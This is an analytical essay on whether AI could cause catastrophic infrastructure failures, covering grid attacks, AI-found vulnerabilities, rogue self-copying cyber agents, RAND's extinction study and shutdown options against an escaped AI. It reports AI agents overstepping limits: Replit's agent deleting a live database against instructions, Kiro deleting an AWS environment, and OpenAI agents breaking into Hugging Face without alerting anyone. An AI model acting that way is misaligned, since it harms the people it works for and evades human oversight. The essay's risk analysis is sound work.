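Attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine, and mistakes in the code probably kept the 2016 attack near Kyiv from damaging equipment. Complicated secrecy rules are another obstacle, because officers can't plan to use a tool they haven't heard of. Sophisticated attacks also need experts, who are scarce. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that such an attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which helps to explain why cyberattacks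 played a fairly modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Sulmeyer expects AI agents, which pursue a goal with some independence, to help mainly with the shortage of experts. If an attack on one electricity company took 5,000 hours of skilled work, attacking 100 would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 280 people. If AI did 90% of the work, about 28 people would be enough.

The other two limits look harder to remove. An attacker could use AI to rehearse on a simulated network, but the simulation would be only as good as the attacker's information about the real one. Faster software doesn't change secrecy rules, but those rules bind only governments, so they would not hold back a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own.

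### How large an attack on the grid would have to be

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 study by Matthew van der Merwe for the AI policy research centre GovAI, works out how large a blackout attackers would have to cause to do $100 billion of damage. They would have to leave about 100 million people without electricity for around a week, which the study estimates would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as the worst cyberattack on a grid so far.

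A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days, about 12,000 times as large as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which affected about 230,000 people for up to six hours, or at most 57,500 person-days. Accidents and storms have come much closer. The North American blackout of 2003 amounted to at most 60 million person-days, and the one in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria to at least 277 million. A disruption of this size is therefore physically possible, but of these events only the hurricane came within a factor of three.

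GovAI examines two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage essential grid equipment, or they could set off a cascading failure and then keep the power off. In both cases, the main obstacle is coordinating many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than one hard technical step that AI might suddenly make easy.

Extra labour would not completely remove this obstacle, because each additional target is another chance of getting caught. If defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each of 200 intrusions in advance, and the chances are independent, the probability that they miss all 200 is less than 2%. But noticing one intrusion would not necessarily expose the rest. The Chinese hackers whom American agencies described in 2024 had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

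AI companies use damage scenarios to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need costly safeguards. GovAI thinks the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for safeguards aimed specifically at it. A model that let lower-skilled groups carry it out would probably create worse dangers in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to do it, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain them outside of war, so it is unclear how much AI would add to the risk from them.

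GovAI considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier and therefore more useful as a warning level. At the same cost per person, it would amount to 70 million person-days, slightly more than the 2003 blackout. That blackout began in Ohio, where power lines touched trees and alarm software had failed. To repeat it, an attacker would have to start a cascade but would not have to keep the power off for a week. Such an attack would still be about 1,200 times as large as the one in Ukraine.

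These arguments concern what should trigger safeguards, and they do not rule out the larger attack. A war between major powers would weaken the restraint that GovAI describes. Even so, at the daily death rates of past blackouts, the $100 billion scenario would kill roughly 6,000 to 14,000 people. That would be a terrible disaster, but tens of thousands of times smaller than a global catastrophe.

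### What AI could do by late 2026

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review summarised by the technology news site TechInformed, found that AI systems at the start of 2026 still could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. But their skills were improving fast. In tests by the security company Irregular, cited by the law and policy site Just Security, leading models' success rate on expert-level hacking problems rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to 60% late that year.

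In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organisations could use it through Project Glasswing to secure their own software. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not establish a clear practical gain in finding them.

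AI has also lowered the skill an attacker needs. In earlier tests, RAND found no statistically significant benefit to people who used the AI models of 2025 for hacking tasks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the agents available by April 2026 had made such tasks possible for many more people, including those without special expertise. Its tests had no defenders actively trying to stop the intruder, so they probably overstate what a novice could do to a well-run company. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the American government, found in its own tests that one of 18 models could carry out every stage of an attack.

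Real attacks suggest that AI's biggest effect so far has been on poorly protected targets. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in a widespread attack that February. The victims had weak passwords and lacked basic protections. In July, attackers hit more than 100 American water facilities, according to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Each facility serves a small area, so attacking them one at a time was rarely worth a skilled hacker's effort. AI makes it practical to attack many at once. GovAI identifies this kind of coordination, on a larger scale, as the obstacle to causing a huge blackout.

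Iranian hackers also shut down a British power plant for four days that month. Experts suspect that they used AI, but how much it helped is unclear. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* treats the incident as a warning of much worse to come, but acknowledges that the plant seems to have been minor and the damage small.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and ban users. It loses that control if it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. That would put them about level with the closed models of March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared, so it is unclear from the estimate alone whether an unrestricted model of that class is already available. In late August,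 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common in the coming months.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) tries to estimate what wider access would cost. It studies worms that destroy or encrypt data, and identifies the main obstacle as finding a flaw that lets a program take control of widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both exploited such flaws using tools that had been stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and published. The paper estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion.

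They then asked cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such a tool within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely about details. The median expert thought AI would reach this level in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now consider that forecast conservative because of Mythos, although in July they did not think any public model met their definition.

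Many respondents thought giving trusted defenders a four-month head start would reduce the damage, but some doubted four months was long enough. Epoch AI's estimate implies a somewhat longer head start if companies keep their best models restricted.

### Could an autonomous weapon get loose?

GovAI's grid study is about people who misuse AI. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, are more worried about a weapon that its owners can't stop. They expect governments to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help, and consider the loss of such an agent a credible route to catastrophe. Their argument has four steps:

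1. Governments, especially weaker ones, want to be able to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water. An automatic weapon could also retaliate after an attack had killed a country's leaders or cut them off.
2. Fear of falling behind pushes governments to deploy these agents before testing them properly.
3. An armed drone runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a software agent can copy itself to computers around the world.
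4. Defenders then have to find every copy, because any that survive can spread again.

If this is right, it matters most for how long a failure lasts. Past victims recovered within hours or weeks partly because attackers didn't return after every repair, but a self-copying agent might keep returning.

Later events have supported the assumption about autonomy. Dubber and Lazar acknowledged in 2025 that agents were weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network, but thought developers would soon overcome this. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face without authorisation, and none of them alerted a human. Dubber and Lazar also answer the objection that AI is too brittle for such work by pointing out that WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion of damage without any ability to adapt. That is a good answer about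 spreading malware, but keeping a power grid down is harder because engineers can disconnect the computers and operate breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine.

Self-copying is a more doubtful assumption. The most capable models take up hundreds of gigabytes and need powerful chips. Dubber and Lazar accept that spreading one model across many ordinary computers would make it slower and easier to detect, but they see this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. The delays could be severe. If each word had to pass through 30 computers in turn, at 50 milliseconds per step, it would take 1.5 seconds to produce, and a 10,000-word plan would take over four hours. An agent in a few large data centres would run much faster, but the owners could switch them off.

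An agent would also need the infrastructure it was attacking. Copies in a region without power would shut down when their batteries and generator fuel ran out, and an internet failure would cut the surviving copies off from one another. This dependence makes it harder to imagine an agent keeping the whole world's power off for months, though it would not stop a weapon that attacked one country from computers in another.

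Governments also have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons. NotPetya damaged Russian companies as well as Ukrainian ones, and the unpredictability that Sulmeyer describes would be worse in a weapon that chose its own targets. Dubber and Lazar themselves note that nuclear powers have publicly favoured keeping AI out of launch decisions. A government that expected to be destroyed might care less about side effects. Dubber and Lazar doubt that a ban would work, since inspectors could hardly verify it and code leaks easily.

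They make a good case that a rogue agent could be damaging and hard to remove, but they don't estimate how many people it would kill. They use "catastrophe" for events as small as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people. Even a disaster that large would require widespread failures of water, food or medical care, which the manual controls and offline backups they recommend are meant to prevent.

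### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 100,222 published by researchers in 2026 as of mid-November, more than double the total for 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). VulnCheck researcher Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth to AI.

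Attackers have exploited few of the flaws found with AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's results for the first half of the year. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers were known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 appeared in the standard public list of vulnerabilities, and attackers had exploited one of those. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes that advanced AI currently helps defenders more than attackers.

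A constant share of a growing total still means more attacks. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google found almost 100% growth in exploitation. VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) gives VulnCheck's total by mid-November as 1,363. If the two counts are comparable, the rate rose from about 80 a month in the first half of the year to about 190 a month from July to mid-November. Neither count would include flaws that a government had found and was saving for a war, which matter most for a catastrophe.

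A published flaw is most dangerous between the release of a patch and its installation. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If a patch comes out when the flaw is published, and operators install it on half of the remaining machines every 30 days, about 16% of machines would still be vulnerable after 80 days, compared with 6% after 120.

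Installing patches faster can also cause outages, because there is less time to test them. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. The US Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked an outage on the NSA's classified network in November 2026 to patching. Microsoft fixed 1,094 flaws in its main update that month, and a bank or hospital has to check that each update works with its own software.

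*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for organisations to patch quickly and use AI to watch for attacks. Patching quickly seems right for flaws that attackers are already using. But nearly 99% of the flaws published in 2026 have no known exploitation, so operators could usually test the patches for those flaws on a few machines first. Bressers likewise thinks defenders should concentrate on the flaws that matter most.

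Some equipment never gets patched. Controllers in power stations and waterworks can stay in service for decades, sometimes after their makers have stopped supporting them, and updating one may require shutting down the process it runs. The Center for AI Safety thinks attackers have the advantage for now because they can search thousands of systems for the same weakness, while defenders have to fix each device individually.

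Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more seems to depend on who is defending. A large cloud company can use AI to find a flaw and correct it across its network within hours, but a small waterworks may not employ anyone who could install the correction. The waterworks can still disconnect its controllers from the internet, keep staff who can run the pumps by hand, and fit mechanical devices that prevent dangerous pressures whatever the computer does. These measures work even against flaws that nobody has discovered. The American government has begun Project Watershed 250, a six-month programme to find and fix weaknesses at facilities in Texas. S&P Global (2026) reports that the White House launched Gold Eagle, a broader AI initiative for critical infrastructure, in July.

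### When an AI tool causes the outage

AI can also break systems without an attacker. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, an AI coding tool, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro make changes by itself, and it deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on.

Amazon disputed this account. It blamed human error, saying someone had given the tool broader permissions than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any software or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon then required a second person to review access to live systems.

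The two accounts are mostly compatible. Wrong permissions allowed the deletion, but an engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated before deleting a working system. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it to make no changes, but the customer recovered the data. Both cases were small and reversible, and ordinary precautions such as limited permissions, separate backups and human approval would have prevented or contained them.

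A larger effect may come from the number of changes. If a company makes 1,000 changes a month and one in 10,000 causes a serious outage, it will have a serious outage about every ten months. If AI lets it make 10,000 changes a month at the same error rate, it will have one about every month. The error rate would have to fall tenfold to keep outages as rare as before. AI could reduce the error rate by testing changes more thoroughly than people do, so the result depends on whether companies use some of the time they save to check changes. The official accounts of November's outages do not show that AI caused them.

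AI might also shorten repairs. Rogers took 14 hours to find the cause of its 2022 outage, and a system that could read thousands of error messages at once might have found it much sooner. But this works only if engineers can still reach the AI. A company that relies on a model in another company's data centre could lose access to it when its own connection fails, much as Facebook's engineers lost access to their diagnostic tools in 2021.

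### Depending on a few AI companies

As more organisations build AI into their work, an outage at an AI company disrupts them as well as people using its chatbot. In June 2025 a routine software update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers and disrupted ChatGPT for much of a day. Having a second AI provider doesn't always help. Cloudflare's failure in November 2025 disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because both relied on Cloudflare to deliver their services.

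For now, most users can go back to working without AI for a few hours, but this could become harder as they lose practice. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or heavier workloads could explain some of the decline. Still, a similar loss of skill among grid operators or emergency dispatchers would make an AI outage more dangerous.

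Widespread use of one model could also cause many organisations to make the same mistake at the same time. If 100 electricity companies used the same model to decide how to respond to an unusual fault, a bad recommendation could affect all of them, even if their networks shared no equipment. Human operators at different companies are less likely to make identical mistakes within the same minute.

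An operator can reduce its dependence on AI providers by keeping an open-weight model on its own computers, where it will work without the internet as long as there is electricity. These models are also attractive to attackers, because no company can cut off their access. Restricting open-weight models might therefore make attacks harder while leaving hospitals and utilities more dependent on a few AI providers.

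## Infrastructure failure as the cause of a catastrophe, or as one step towards it

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe by disrupting infrastructure may mean either of two things. The disruption could itself kill people on a catastrophic scale, because they run out of water, food or medical care. Or it could make another threat deadlier, for example by slowing the response to a pandemic. Past outages are relevant evidence about the first possibility. They are much weaker evidence about the second, because an outage could slow the response to a pandemic without directly harming anyone.

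### Could disruption alone kill a tenth of humanity?

To cause a global catastrophe, an infrastructure failure would have to kill at least a tenth of humanity. The United States and the European Union together have about 790 million people, slightly less than a tenth, so a disaster confined to them would fall just short even if it killed everyone there. If half the world lost electricity, a fifth of those people would have to die. Past blackouts killed people far too slowly for that, so the failure would have to last until people ran out of food or clean water and hit many countries at about the same time.

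A single flaw shared by many systems could make them all fail at once. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of bringing down each of the world's ten largest grids. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of bringing down at least eight is about 5%. If all ten grids use the same controller, and one attack on it would bring down either all of them or none, the chance is 50%. To make the failure last, the attacker could destroy equipment that takes months to replace, such as large transformers.

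In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) trace how an AI-related failure might grow into a permanent disaster. They point out that a society can still have equipment and skilled people but be unable to get them where it needs them. If phones stop working, repair crews work more slowly, which keeps the phones down for longer.

There are good reasons to doubt that all this would happen on the necessary scale. Real grids are much less alike than the ten in the example, because their equipment varies in age and manufacturer. GovAI's study found that even for a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people, the main obstacle would be coordinating attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

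Repairs also work against the attacker. Suppose crews repair a share *r* of the broken sites each day, while the attacker breaks a share *a* of the working ones. The share of sites that are broken then settles at

*a* / (*a* + *r*)

If crews repair 20% of the broken sites each day and the attacker breaks 5% of the working ones, the share of sites that are broken will settle at a fifth. To keep 80% of them broken, the attacker would have to break 80% of the working sites every day. If the damage is so severe that crews can repair only 1% a day, breaking 4% a day is enough. Physical damage therefore matters much more than erased software. The share of working sites the attacker can break each day also falls as the repairs go on, because once crews have disconnected a substation from outside networks and begun running it by hand, a remote attacker can't easily break it again.

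People are dispersed and adaptable too. Some 700 million already live without electricity, and many more grow much of their own food. But this is a stronger argument against extinction than against the death of a tenth of humanity. More than four billion people live in towns and cities and depend on others for food and water. The death of a fifth of them would be a global catastrophe, even if everyone else coped well.

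*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes a scenario in which hackers backed by a hostile state release an adaptive virus against another country's financial system. The virus spreads through AI systems around the world, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Recovery is slow, partly because the virus exploits a flaw in the design of a chip. Although Martin was looking for worst cases, the scenario ends with economic collapse and unrest, and Martin doesn't explain how a large share of humanity would die. The scenario belongs to a wider group in which society gradually becomes more fragile. Martin rates this group as highly plausible but moderate to low in severity, because most of the scenarios have no obvious path to an existential catastrophe, though these ratings are intuitive.

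### RAND's study of extinction

The best-known attempt to test whether AI could kill everyone is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

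They examined three methods:

- **Nuclear war.** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few to irradiate all farmland, and some people would survive the nuclear winter.
- **Engineered diseases.** They could not rule this out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of diseases might do worse. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.
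- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable if someone secretly produced enough of them, though it was unclear how much AI would help.

In each case, the AI system would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without humans to maintain it. The team concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and would not happen by accident, but was possible.

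Infrastructure failure was not one of the three methods, and the team deliberately excluded any collapse that stopped short of extinction, so their results offer limited comfort. An event that killed 90% of humanity would leave about 800 million survivors and would not count as extinction, but it would kill nine times as many people as the threshold for a global catastrophe. The gap between extinction and global catastrophe is clearest in the nuclear result. In 2022 Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

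The study also treats the methods mostly one at a time. It acknowledges that a capable enemy might combine them, and that the survivors of a collapse would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster (quoted in The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extreme risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). The group objected that nothing would limit an advanced AI system to three methods, and that the team had tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. One reader answered that the reply needed a concrete counterexample. Both the group and the reader are partly right. Showing that three methods are difficult doesn't show that every method is, but a method that nobody can describe gives no basis for an estimate. The group also objected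 that an AI system could take control without killing many people. This objection is more relevant to infrastructure, because an AI system could disrupt it to coerce people.

### Would an AI system cut off its own electricity?

RAND's researchers expect that if a disaster killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations need people to supply fuel and make repairs, and data centres need power, cooling and spare parts. An AI system that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason to protect the grid, at least until robots could do this work.

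But this only deters a system that aims to keep running. A person who uses AI to attack a grid may not care whether the AI survives, so a system following that person's instructions might not protect itself. A system could also damage the grid by mistake. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, raises the possibility that a highly capable AI system might do immense damage while pursuing some other goal, because it is indifferent to human survival. Such a system might keep a few data centres supplied with electricity and let the surrounding cities lose power, since it would have no reason to protect anyone else's supply.

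An AI system also does not have to remain active for the damage to continue. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a single action could start a cascade that continues by itself, although anyone proposing such a cascade would have to explain how it spreads and why the usual barriers fail.

Dependence on electricity doesn't stop an AI-assisted attack from starting, but it makes the attack harder to sustain. If every copy of the attacking system shuts down when its generators run out of fuel, the system can no longer undo repairs. Crews who fix 20% of the remaining damage each day would then halve it in about three days, while crews who fix 1% a day would need 69 days. An attack that cuts off its own power could cause a very long failure only if it initially destroyed a lot of equipment that is hard to replace.

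An attacker with computers in an unaffected country could keep going for longer, but each country the attacker leaves unaffected can also send help.

### When an outage helps something else succeed

An outage that contributes to a catastrophe can be much smaller than one that causes it alone. It might need to last only days and affect only the people who would otherwise respond. Low death tolls from past outages are weak evidence about this risk. How well responders worked during those outages would be better evidence, and that record is less reassuring. Facebook's engineers lost their diagnostic tools, Rogers staff lost their phones, and the attack on Kyivstar disrupted air-raid alerts.

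If infections in a pandemic double every three days, a ten-day delay lets them grow about tenfold before the response begins. Doctors need communications to report unusual cases, laboratories to share results, and governments to tell people what to do. An outage could also weaken the protection that RAND's researchers considered most important, because remote communities can isolate themselves only if they hear about the disease in time. But a failure that grounded aircraft would slow the spread of infection, and people might stay at home during a blackout.

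An outage could also contribute to a catastrophe by affecting military warning systems. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American screens show a large Soviet missile attack. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that radars and satellites had detected nothing. The false alarm was harmless because the officers could check it against independent information. An outage or cyberattack that removed this information would make a similar error more dangerous, particularly if the loss of communications looked like the first stage of a war. A government would have some reason to interpret it as one, since the attack on Viasat began an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine.

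The size of this effect is very uncertain. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* models nuclear close calls and suggests that a civilisation with nuclear weapons on high alert faces a yearly risk of nuclear war of very roughly 0.1 to 1%, although the risk on Earth seems to have fallen since the Cold War. If the upper figure is right and an outage makes nuclear war ten times as likely for one week, the risk during that week would be about 0.2%. In an international crisis, the starting risk would be higher and confusion from the outage would probably do more harm. Dedicated military networks reduce the danger because they don't need the public internet, but the leaders who must interpret a warning still need reliable news from other sources.

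An attacker could also use disruption to coerce governments. The Existential Risk Observatory points to the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and led the country to surrender. The group argues that an AI system could likewise take control with few deaths and cause extinction later by any means available. It might hire people with stolen money or manipulate them through the media.

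Rotterdam is a weak precedent because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of their country and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI system would need some equivalent of that army to make people obey. Attacks on infrastructure often fail to make a country give up. Russia began bombing Ukraine's power grid in October 2022, and Ukrainians kept fighting through several winters of blackouts. Cutting off a country's electricity doesn't put the attacker in charge of it, though the group is right that killing everyone isn't the only way to gain power.

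Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a more diffuse version. In this version, AI causes several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, infrastructure accidents, disinformation and easier access to biological weapons. These harms make one another much worse and together amount to an existential catastrophe, with no single attack or AI takeover responsible. Bales aims only to show that this is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on ways things could go wrong. The interactions could also reduce the harm. For example, an internet outage would block online disinformation as well as official warnings.

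The main weakness of all these arguments is that they still require something else capable of killing a huge number of people. If an engineered pandemic had a 10% chance of becoming a global catastrophe with working communications and a 12% chance without them, the outage would add two percentage points to the risk. Disruption may also work against an attacker who needs secrecy. A group quietly spreading a disease might not want a sudden national outage, since it would put governments on alert.

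### The Robot Insurgency exercise

An outage might do the most damage to a response by hiding who or what is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, Robot Insurgency, that explored this problem. The researchers ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a course of action to the president.

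Across the four sessions, 17 of the 50 places went to current or former government officials and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the twelve people in the third session were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth was a current or former official.

In the first half, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, after investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories, but they weren't communicating and their motives were unknown.

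Participants found that the best response depended almost entirely on the culprit:

| Suspected source | Response participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An uncontrolled AI system | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the system from spreading |

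The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time. A wrong guess about who had attacked could start a war with a country whose help was essential. Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

The participants wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines and disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure, but did not know which systems those were, whether the government could reach them, or what harm a shutdown would do. In one session, participants pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the phone and internet network, so officials would need another way to talk to companies and allies. All four groups wanted backup systems for essential services. Two groups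 discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

The exercise does not show how likely such an attack is, because the researchers told participants that the agents had spread around the world. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, and that they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. The safety report came out months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but that break-in was far smaller than the attack in the exercise.

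Robot Insurgency is more useful as evidence about attribution. The difficulty of identifying the cause was realistic, since people have misread much simpler failures. Cloudflare initially suspected an attack when the cause was one of its own files, and many people suspected that the unrelated outages of November 2026 had a common cause. The exercise may have made attribution too easy, because the organisers supplied the correct answer after a week. Real investigators might take longer and would have to persuade other governments that they were right.

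### A network that is hard to break is also hard to switch off

A government might want to cause an outage itself if an AI system were spreading through the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers whether the United States could shut down the global internet at short notice to stop an AI system from copying itself and coordinating its copies. The methods it examines are interfering with BGP or DNS and physically disconnecting the places where networks meet.

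None of these ways of shutting down the internet seems reliable. Many companies share control over routing, most of them probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems would detect the disruption and might reverse it. Without DNS, a capable AI system might still reach other computers by their numerical addresses. Disconnecting every physical link quickly enough to help would be impossible, because networks also communicate through private cables and satellites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet, while hospitals, banks and emergency services struggled with the same outage.

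Vermeer also considers setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics, and releasing specialised AI programs to compete with the dangerous system or delete it. The nuclear option might provoke retaliation from countries that mistook it for an attack. The specialised programs don't exist yet, and they might also get out of control. He concludes that the best protection is to prevent such a situation from arising.

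The alternative routes that help a hospital stay online during a cable cut would therefore also help an escaped AI system stay connected. Resilience is still good, since nearly all outages are accidents. But this weakens the resilience argument, because a network's quick recovery is much less reassuring when the danger is something that uses the network than when the danger is a broken network.

Smaller shutdowns are easier. The governments of Egypt and Iran were able to cut off most of their populations because they had power over the internet providers. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, but considers them likely to be an essential part of any wider strategy. AI companies are also working on ways to stop their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its procedures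 after the Hugging Face break-in and wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown automatically. This could work well while the agents are still on the company's computers, but it would do little about copies running elsewhere.

### Severe disruption and permanent loss

Showing that AI could cause enormous disruption does not show that it could end civilisation, though people sometimes argue as if it did. Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two claims and define three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Disruption can be extremely severe without leading to any of these.

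They express the relationship as

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*)

Here *C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, *E* is at least one of the three permanent outcomes, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all of them if the catastrophe happens. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of these probabilities. As an illustration, a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards would add 0.05 percentage points to the probability of *E*. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without such a catastrophe.

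The formula only organizes the argument, but it shows what an argument about infrastructure has to include. Evidence that an attacker could disable several grids bears on *P*(*C*), while evidence about seed stocks, spare transformers, surviving engineers and unaffected countries bears mainly on *Q*. Failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible, so anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent has to explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

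A global catastrophe can also be defined by a death toll of at least a tenth of humanity. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and European society recovered. A similar loss worldwide would far exceed the threshold, but the damage might not be permanent. Humans could also permanently lose their influence without any rise in deaths. That would count as a catastrophe for Sienicki and Sienicki, but it would not meet the death-toll threshold.

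### Dependence that grows without an outage

That last possibility could arise gradually. Companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems make them faster, more cheaply or better. Each step could be sensible, and the power and water might never fail, but people could eventually lose the ability to take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation alone is not enough to cause this, since people delegate all the time and can usually change the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only if no realistic way to reverse it remains.

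Suppose an electricity company lets AI run its grid, and 10% of the remaining staff who can run it by hand leave each year without the company training replacements. About 35% will remain after ten years, and about 12% after twenty. The company still owns the switches and can legally turn the AI off at any time. But if the company finds the AI behaving dangerously, it may have to choose between leaving the AI on and causing a blackout. Sienicki and Sienicki identify this as a basic weakness of the idea that people can always switch off a dangerous system.

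Gradual dependence could therefore make both kinds of catastrophe more likely, even if it never becomes permanent. It makes an outage deadlier because the people and equipment that would have replaced the failed system are gone. It also lets an AI system, or whoever controls it, coerce people without attacking them, by threatening to withdraw a service they can't do without.

This process is still at an early stage in most essential services, and companies can reverse it at a fairly modest cost by training staff and practising manual operation. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should make resilience a core part of their AI strategies as agents become part of economic and social systems. Training and practice are hard to keep up when nothing seems to be going wrong. Frequent small outages force people to practise and show managers which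 backups no longer work. A very reliable AI system would rarely fail, so a company could lose its ability to manage without the system years before anyone had reason to check.

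## How much the record should change an estimate of the risk

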